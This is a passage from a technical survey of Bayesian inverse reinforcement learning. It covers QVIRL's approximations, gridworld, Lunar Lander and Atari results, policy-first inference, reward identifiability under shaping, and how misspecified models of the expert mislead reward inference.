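To get rewards from this distribution, QVIRL has to subtract the value of the next state, which is the maximum of several Gaussian Q-values. Such a maximum isn't Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two Gaussian values with means μ_1 and μ_2, the exact mean of the larger one is

μ_1 Φ(ν) + μ_2 Φ(−ν) + ω φ(ν)

where ω is the standard deviation of the difference between them, ν = (μ_1 − μ_2)/ω, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. A similar formula gives the exact variance. Clark's method treats the result as a Gaussian with this mean and variance, compares it with the next action in the same way, and continues until it has covered all the actions.

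Suppose two actions have independent Q-values, each with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The maximum has a mean of 5.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler alternative, which Bajgar and colleagues call max-mean, uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean. Here it puts the value of the state at 5, which overestimates the previous step's reward by 0.51 when γ is 0.9. The two approximations agree when one action is clearly better than the others. Max-mean worked nearly as well in most tests, and Bajgar and colleagues recommend starting with it.

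After this approximation, each reward is a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities and is itself Gaussian. With one possible next state, its variance is

σ_R² = σ_Q² − 2γ Cov(Q,V) + γ² σ_V²

The covariance matters here too. If an agent stays in A forever, Q and V are the same quantity, so a standard deviation of 10 in the value correctly gives a standard deviation of 1 in the reward. Ignoring the covariance would give 13.5.

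### The likelihood and the prior

The likelihood requires the average of a softmax over Gaussian Q-values, which has no exact formula. QVIRL uses an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, who wanted to measure the uncertainty of image classifiers without training several of them:

P(a|s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp( −β(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + 3β²v_ab/π²) )

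Here μ_a is the mean Q-value of action a, and v_ab is the variance of the difference between the Q-values of a and b. When v_ab is zero, the formula is the ordinary softmax. A larger variance shrinks the gap between two actions and moves their predicted probabilities closer to equal. With more than two actions, the approximate probabilities may not add up to 1. Lu and colleagues therefore rescale them, but QVIRL's printed formula does not include this step.

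QVIRL minimises the sum of two terms:

−Σ_D log P(a|s) + KL(q(R) ‖ P(R))

This objective resembles the negative of the evidence lower bound, but QVIRL averages each action's probability over the posterior and then takes the logarithm, whereas the bound averages the logarithms. The difference matters when the expert faces the same choice many times. Suppose two actions both end the episode, so their Q-values equal their rewards. Let β be 1, and let the difference between the rewards have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the expert picks the first action in 700 out of 1,000 trials, the exact posterior variance of the difference is about 0.005, but minimising QVIRL's objective gives a variance of about 0.82. A wide distribution with a slightly higher mean also predicts 70%, and its second term is smaller because it is closer to the prior. More data of this kind would leave the variance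 at about 0.82.

In a finite MDP, QVIRL can calculate the second term exactly over all states and actions. In a continuous space, it uses small batches of transitions, and the user has to choose a weight for the term. Bajgar and colleagues call this weight λ, as in AVRIL, but here it sets the strength of the prior rather than the link between rewards and Q-values. Bayes' rule doesn't determine either weight. They report that QVIRL is robust to the choice of λ.

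Training shapes the distribution only where there are data, so the uncertainty is least reliable where an apprentice would need it most. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding auxiliary transitions, which need no expert and can come, for example, from test runs of the apprentice or an existing log of other behaviour.

### A hundred gridworlds

To test the posterior, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random grids of 64 cells, with rewards drawn from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. The expert gave five demonstrations of at most five steps on each grid. They drew 5,000 samples per grid with ValueWalk as a reference, and chose AVRIL's λ on ten other grids to bring AVRIL as close as possible to ValueWalk.

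| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

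QVIRL's intervals were well calibrated, while almost half of the true rewards fell outside AVRIL's. But a method can be well calibrated without learning much from the data. The rewards were drawn from the prior, so a method that returned the prior unchanged would also put 90% of them inside the interval, with an average log density of about −2.52. Even ValueWalk improved on this only slightly, because 25 observed steps provide little information about most of the 64 cells. With so little data, the test also couldn't show whether QVIRL's variance stays too large when an expert repeats the same choice many times.

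The apprentices' returns are better evidence that QVIRL learned from the demonstrations. In the next table, 0 is the return of a random policy under the true reward and 100 is the return of the best policy. "Mean" policies maximise the average return over each method's posterior, and "CVaR" policies maximise the average over the worst 10% of that posterior. The last two columns show how every policy performs on ValueWalk's posterior.

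| Policy | True return | Average return | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's mean policy did almost as well as ValueWalk's, while AVRIL's did worse than acting at random. The best policy for the true reward looks risky under the posterior because it passes through cells that the demonstrations give little information about.

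Switching to the cautious CVaR policy lowered the average return of QVIRL's apprentice by 16.8 and raised its worst-case return by only 0.7, well within the statistical error. The same switch lowered the average return of ValueWalk's apprentice by 4.4 and raised its worst-case return by 2.2. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. The sampled rewards in the nine-cell test were often skewed towards low values, and a Gaussian, which is symmetric, can't reproduce that skew.

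Its uncertainty can still be useful in a simple case. On another small grid, only one cell's reward was unknown, and that cell lay on a short cut to the goal. The only demonstration was consistent with either a good or a bad reward there. Planning with the posterior mean gave the short cut a Q-value of 8.0, against 5.2 for going around. Planning with a reward two standard deviations below the mean lowered the short cut's value to 2.7, so the apprentice went around.

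### From Lunar Lander to Atari

Bajgar and colleagues next compared QVIRL with AVRIL, IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning on Lunar Lander and on a simulated highway, where a car has to drive fast without hitting others. QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to come close to the expert's performance, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up once they had 15 trajectories on Lunar Lander or three on the highway. QVIRL also predicted held-out actions well after a single demonstration, while the others overfitted at first.

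These larger tests don't measure calibration, because nobody compared QVIRL's reward intervals with a sampled posterior outside the gridworlds. ValueWalk had run on LunarLander in 2024, so at least a rough comparison would have been possible.

On the Atari games, QVIRL learned from raw images and 20 demonstrations per game. Bayesian REX had earlier inferred rewards from Atari images, but it needed ranked demonstrations and trained its features separately. QVIRL trains the whole network together with the posterior.

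| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL scored slightly below IQ-Learn in both games, but the differences were within statistical error. Behavioural cloning, which infers no reward, came close to both in Pong, where the highest possible score is 21. The scores therefore show that keeping a posterior did little harm to performance, but they don't test the posterior itself.

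The log-likelihoods measure how well each method predicted the expert's actions in games outside the training data. QVIRL did best, partly because it averages over uncertain Q-values, which makes its predictions less extreme, while the other methods had only point estimates. Its predictions were still poor. If the figures are averages per action, as in the other tests, guessing at random among the six actions available in each game would score −1.79, better than any of the four methods.

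Scaling up also required more prior knowledge. The prior for the Atari rewards combines four ways of comparing images, such as the similarity of small patches and of the motion between frames. Bajgar and colleagues set the weights of these four by hand for each game. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on a graphics processor. Every other run took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core, including those on Lunar Lander, where ValueWalk had needed hours. On small grids, QVIRL is little or no faster than ValueWalk.

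### Choosing demonstrations with QVIRL

Most rules for choosing questions require estimates of uncertainty about Q-values or policies, but AVRIL provides them only for rewards. To include AVRIL in a gridworld test, Bajgar and colleagues sampled rewards from its posterior and ran value iteration for each sample, which reintroduced the planning that AVRIL avoids.

In this test, the learner could choose up to 30 starting cells and received a five-step demonstration from each. When the learner chose cells to maximise the expected information about the reward, QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations.

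On Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one full trajectory and then chose starting states for ten-step demonstrations from 100 candidates. Both the information-based rule and ActiveVaR, which selects the states with the largest possible loss, did much better than random choice. The test included no other alternatives, so it doesn't show whether a simpler measure of uncertainty would have worked as well.

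### Inferring policies first and rewards second

Another way to avoid repeated planning is to infer what the expert does before asking why. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed this in 2011, in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, because they found the softmax model of the expert hard to justify. They first infer a posterior over policies from the demonstrations. They then put a prior on how far the expert's policy falls short of the best one, and use it to weight the rewards:

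P(R|D) = ∫ P(R|π) P(π|D) dπ

For a finite set of candidate rewards, the program samples K policies and calculates the loss of each policy under each reward. This takes one planning run per candidate reward, however many policies it samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average error in the estimated values is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1−γ)√K)

With 1,000 policies and γ = 0.9, this is about 1.0, on a scale where values can reach 10.

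Judging rewards only by this loss has a drawback, because no demonstration can count against the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a version that avoids this problem. They study groups in which each agent cares about its own reward and, to some degree, about the rewards of the others. In the usual Bayesian approach, the program has to work out for every candidate reward how all the agents would respond to each other, which is harder than planning for one. Their method works in two steps:

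1. Sample policies that fit the demonstrations. This needs neither rewards nor planning.
2. For a candidate reward, calculate the Q-values of a sampled policy and the softmax policy that these Q-values imply. The smaller the gap between the two policies, the more probable the reward.

The calculation in the second step is linear in the rewards because the policy is fixed. In the A/B example, suppose a sampled policy goes to A 80% of the time and β is 0.2. The reward (1, 0) implies going to A 86% of the time, which gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. The all-zero reward implies 50% and a divergence of 0.19, and the reward (0, 1) implies 14% and a divergence of 1.09. The all-zero reward now fits worse than (1, 0), as it should.

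A reward's weight is its prior probability times exp(−cΔ), where Δ is the gap. The user sets c to reflect how closely the agents are expected to follow the softmax rule, so the width of the reward posterior depends partly on c even with unlimited demonstrations. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave out a normaliser that appears in the exact formula and differs from policy to policy. They checked this omission, whereas the one in the 2007 paper went unchecked. Across 200 sampled policies in each of several random games, the normaliser typically varied by less than 20%.

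They tested the method on random games with three players and 512 states, using 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps. The demonstrations came from different combinations of four agents, which helps because an agent's concern for others affects its behavior differently with different partners. The errors in the table are scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Error in altruism | Time |
|---|---|---|
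| Policies first, several groups | 0.024 | 384 s |
| Solving for the agents' joint behaviour, several groups | 0.040 | 6,200 s |
| Policies first, one group | 0.352 | 296 s |
| Solving for the agents' joint behaviour, one group | 0.059 | 900 s |

With several groups, inferring policies first was more accurate and 16 times faster. With one group it was still faster but much less accurate, so this approach worked well only when the data were varied enough.

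In a second test, three simulated chefs who were indifferent or slightly hostile to each other worked in pairs in a kitchen with 3,420 states. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism. It behaved much like a partner built from the true rewards, even though none of the demonstrations were altruistic. Partners built with a competing method based on Q-learning did not help the chefs more when designed to be more helpful, and sometimes left them worse off.

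The simulated agents in both tests followed the same softmax rule that the method uses to evaluate rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis measured the errors in the estimates but not the calibration of the posterior, so these results support the accuracy of the inferred rewards more than the accuracy of the stated uncertainty.

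## What faster inference does not fix: wrong models of the expert and indistinguishable rewards

ValueWalk and QVIRL reduce the time needed to approximate the posterior, but even the exact posterior may not identify the expert's reward. It may stay wide however long the learner watches, because several rewards predict the same behaviour. It may also become narrow around a wrong reward if the expert doesn't choose actions the way the likelihood assumes.

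### Rewards that predict the same choices

Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is known as potential shaping. The agent gains γΦ(s′) by moving to s′ and pays Φ(s′) one step later, when the discount makes the two amounts equal. To see the effect on the Q-values, put Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) into the Bellman equation for R′:

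R′(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ [Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)] = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

Every Q-value in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s). A Boltzmann expert's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the actions' Q-values, so they stay the same.

In the three-cell corridor with a reward of 1 in cell 3, let Φ be the optimal values of cells 1, 2 and 3, which are 8.1, 9 and 10. The shaped reward is then 0 for every step to the right, and −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9 for a step to the left from cells 1, 2 and 3. An expert with this reward doesn't care which cell it is in and only dislikes stepping left. It still behaves exactly like the expert who wants to reach cell 3, and makes the same mistakes equally often.

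In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that, when rewards depend on the state and action, unlimited data from a Boltzmann expert determines the reward except for shaping, provided the learner knows β. Cao and colleagues had already characterised the ambiguity for a maximum-entropy expert and counted the numbers left free. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward has 50 values, but the policy supplies only 40 independent probabilities because those in each state add up to one, so 10 numbers remain free, one per state.

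If the learner doesn't know β, the scale of the rewards is ambiguous too, because the likelihood contains only the product βQ*. Skalse and Abate note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a wrong β therefore doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. This holds only if all the rewards can be rescaled together. In the earlier example with destinations A and B, suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0 and the true β is 0.2, but the learner assumes a β of 2. If it already knows that B is worth 0, it will conclude that A is worth 0.1 and wrongly prefer a third destination, known to be worth 0.5, to A.

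A bounded prior can also prevent the learner from fitting the expert's choices. If the learner assumes a β of 0.02, it needs a reward difference of 10 between A and B to explain those choices. A uniform prior between −1 and 1 on each reward allows a difference of at most 2, so the posterior concentrates at that limit and predicts that the expert will go to A 59% of the time, when the actual rate is 86%.

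### Where the prior has the last word

Split the reward into a part u that affects the expert's choices and a part v that doesn't. The posterior is then

P(u,v|D) ∝ P(D|u) P(u) P(v|u)

so P(v|u,D) = P(v|u). Once the data have determined u, the distribution of v is whatever the prior says it is for that u.

Suppose the prior gives r_A and r_B independent Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unlimited data show that A is worth exactly 1 more than B. The average of the two rewards still has its prior distribution, so r_A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The probability that A is better than a third destination worth 1.5 is 8%. With a prior standard deviation of 3, it would be 32%. Observing more trips to A or B would not bring these two probabilities closer.

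A posterior at least shows the user that the question is open, which a single estimate of r_A would not. But the approximation has to preserve the spread along v, and AVRIL's single set of Q-values doesn't. The user also has to treat the 8% as a consequence of the prior, not a finding about the expert.

### Data that can tell the rewards apart

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state removes some of the ambiguity. It rules out the shaped reward in the corridor, which assigns different rewards to different actions in the same cell. The expert's mistakes can help resolve the remaining ambiguity. The table shows how often a Boltzmann expert with β = 1 steps right under two rewards that a perfect expert's behaviour could not distinguish.

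| Cell | Likes cell 3 (reward 1) | Dislikes cell 1 (reward −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 71% |
| 2 | 85% | 71% |
| 3 | 71% | 50% |

Cao and colleagues give a general condition for maximum-entropy experts in environments without random transitions. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state. If a chain of these links connects all the states, unlimited data determine a state-only reward up to a constant. The corridor meets this condition. A chessboard on which the agent must move to a neighbouring square every turn doesn't, because white and black squares alternate. If γ is 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1.11 from that of every black one doesn't change the agent's choices.

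When rewards also depend on actions, a second environment or discount factor can resolve the ambiguity. A change to the reward that preserves behaviour under one discount factor usually alters it under another. Cao and colleagues tested this on a problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given the exact policy for γ = 0.95, their program reproduced the policy from each of six random starting points but failed to recover the true reward. With the policy for γ = 0.25 added, it recovered the reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about ten times smaller than before.

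The two situations have to differ enough to resolve the ambiguity in the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the ambiguity remains if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward. If the situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. It may also be hard to find an expert with the same goals but a different, known discount factor, so watching one expert in two environments is more practical.

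Deadlines can also help identify the reward. On the last step before a deadline, the expert's choice reflects only immediate rewards and any known final reward, while earlier choices also reflect the future. Kim, Garg and colleagues used this in 2021 to prove that the reward can be identified up to a constant in some deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. In the corridor, three-step episodes from cell 1 are enough in principle, but the likelihood has to let the policy depend on the time left, which the 2007 model doesn't.

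Comparisons between trajectories can carry more information than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition, if the person's errors follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β. Error-free comparisons reveal less, because they show only which fragment is better, not by how much.

This information comes from how often people make mistakes, so it is only as reliable as the model of those mistakes. For example, someone who dislikes cell 1 has no reason to prefer either direction in cell 3, but may keep stepping to the right out of habit. The learner would take this as evidence that the person likes cell 3.

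### Moving to a new environment

Shaping is harmless if the apprentice only needs a good policy for the environment where the expert acted, because rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policy there. Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity in most other kinds of data is also harmless for this purpose.

Suppose someone swaps the controls in the corridor, so that "right" moves the agent left. An apprentice that learned a reward of 1 in cell 3 plans again and presses "left". An apprentice with the shaped reward still avoids "left", so it goes to cell 1 and stays there. If both start in cell 1, the apprentice with the shaped reward earns nothing, while the other earns 8.1.

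The problem arises because the shaped reward is attached to the actions, whose effects have changed. If it depended on the cell where the agent arrives, shaping would preserve the best policy under any transitions, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. But rewards that depend on the next state introduce another ambiguity when transitions are random. Suppose a bet wins half the time. A reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average as −9 for winning and 10 for losing, so the expert behaves the same under both. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the bet is worth 0.9 under the first reward and −7.1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, the data essentially do not constrain the average reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed.

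### A confident posterior around the wrong reward

Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. The expert's discount factor is 0.8, so the delayed reward has a present value of 0.66. With β = 5, the expert takes the immediate reward 85% of the time. The learner knows β and the immediate reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.95. To explain the same choices, it must infer a delayed reward of 0.85 instead of 2.

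The posterior narrows around the wrong answer, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 after 100 choices and about 0.007 after 10,000. The learner's prediction that the expert will take the immediate reward 85% of the time is exactly right, so checking it on more choices of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. An apprentice that discounts by 0.95 would also take the immediate reward, although the delayed one is worth 1.55 to it.

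Tests on simulated experts rarely expose this problem. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues measured calibration on experts that followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. The results show that QVIRL's intervals are accurate when the model of the expert is right, but they don't show whether the intervals are accurate for human experts.

The model can be wrong in other ways. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the features supplied to the learner inevitably leave out some of what the expert cared about. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses people who are still learning a task and whose policy therefore changes over time. Earlier work on modelling imperfect people assumed a fixed policy, as the 2007 model does.

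### How much harm a small error can do

Skalse and Abate proved that a small error in the model of the expert can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same way. No matter how close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more, which corresponds to an angle of at least 60 degrees after standardisation. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities. Arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can also lead to rewards whose distance is close to 1.

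Shaping explains the result for discount factors. Suppose the true reward is 91 for entering a certain state, −9 for each step the expert stays there, and −100 for leaving. An expert with a discount factor of 0.91 gains nothing from a visit, because 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0. A learner that assumes 0.90 infers that the state has no value. But with a discount factor of 0.90, entering and then leaving is worth 91 − 90 = 1, which may be more than any other option is worth.

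The example depends on large rewards that almost cancel, and a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 would give such rewards practically no probability. In the delayed-reward example, a small error does little harm. If the expert's discount factor is 0.94 and the learner assumes 0.95, the learner infers a reward of 1.90 instead of 2. The theorems show that Bayesian IRL has no general guarantee against small errors, but not that small errors usually cause large ones. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards, though the remaining set must include the true reward.

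The distance also does not account for how much an apprentice would lose by choosing wrongly. The Boltzmann expert goes to A 50.05% of the time if A is better than B by 0.001, and 49.95% of the time if B is better by the same amount. A tiny error in the observed policy could therefore reverse the inferred preference. That reversal counts as the greatest possible distance, but an apprentice that chose the wrong destination would lose only 0.009.

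*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more favourable result under a stronger assumption. If a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does. A slightly wrong β meets this condition because it only changes the scale of the reward. The short-sighted expert does not meet it. When the delay grows from five steps to ten, the learner's estimate of the delayed reward falls from 0.85 to 0.36, so no single reward explains both sets of choices.

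### Separating preferences from irrationality

This inconsistency is useful because it shows that the model is wrong. If the learner treats the discount factor as unknown, it can infer from the two delays together that the discount factor is 0.8 and the reward is 2. It might seem that, with enough varied data, a learner could infer all of a person's biases along with their preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The learner sees only the policy, and many pairs of reward and planner produce the same policy. Each of the following pairs explains an expert who always steps right in the corridor.

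| How the expert plans | What the expert wants |
|---|---|
| Makes the total reward as large as possible | To be in cell 3 |
| Steps right whatever the reward is | Nothing |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | To step right for its own sake |
| Makes the total reward as small as possible | To stay away from cell 3 |

For any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour from it. Without assumptions about the planner, the behaviour therefore gives no information about the reward. Whatever policy the apprentice follows, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can specify what the person does in each of them.

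Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The second and third pairs in the table add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth pair reverses the signs in the first, so the two are almost equally simple.

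Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones. One piece of evidence is anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to affect how much people will pay. A realistic planner would have to account for the strength of this effect, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Bayesian IRL avoids the theorem's conclusion by assuming a planner. For instance, the Boltzmann model with a positive β rules out an expert who tries to minimise reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't justify them. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. The argument does not rule out useful inference about people, but the user has to defend the model of the expert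 on grounds other than its fit to the behaviour.

### Richer models of experts and rewards

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make the model of the expert more realistic: adding known features of human behaviour by hand, or learning the model from data. Bayes' rule works with any likelihood, so a model built either way can replace the Boltzmann formula. In 2015, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about the near future.

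In the Boltzmann model, one mistake by the expert can outweigh a great deal of evidence. If the better of two actions leads by 9 and β is 2, the model gives the worse action a probability of about 1 in 66 million. A model in which 1% of choices are random gives it a probability of 1 in 200. In 2014, Zheng and colleagues addressed occasional mistakes by giving each observed action its own reliability, assuming that only a few actions are badly wrong.

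Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled people who combine routines instead of planning each step. A taxi driver might reach a landmark by first driving to a familiar place nearby, and a standard learner could infer that the driver likes the detour. In a simulated taxi world with 500 states, the learner had to find which cells the driver could enter without penalty. Given five journeys, the model with routines stayed accurate while ordinary Bayesian IRL failed. The model with routines was also much better at predicting the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of following links from one Wikipedia article to another. It kept its advantage when the learner had only vague information about which routines were available.

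Modelling the expert more realistically takes more computation, because the learner sees only single actions and has to consider every way of dividing a journey into routines. The number of ways can grow exponentially. Cundy and Filan's sampler was based on PolicyWalk. The faster methods, ValueWalk and QVIRL, don't carry over automatically, because they calculate rewards by assuming that the expert acts optimally after the current step.

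The reward may also depend on what the person has already done. Someone who has to take coffee to an office earns a reward there only after visiting the coffee machine, so no reward based on location alone describes the task. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia represent such a reward by a reward machine, which has a few memory states and rules for moving between them. Combining the memory state with the person's location gives an ordinary MDP, so the Boltzmann likelihood applies as before.

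The experiments used three gridworlds and a noisy simulated expert. On the coffee task, the apprentice earned 0.68 per episode, compared with the expert's 0.55. When one machine made stronger coffee worth twice as much, the apprentice earned 2.0 and the expert 1.37. When the task was to reach a charger while avoiding hazards, both earned 1.0. However, the learner was given the number of memory states and the possible reward values in advance.

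The method returns only the best machine it finds, because averaging two machines has no clear meaning. As a result, it doesn't show which other machines fit almost as well. A user could instead keep a set of sampled machines and average a policy's return over them, but sampling would still require planning for each candidate.
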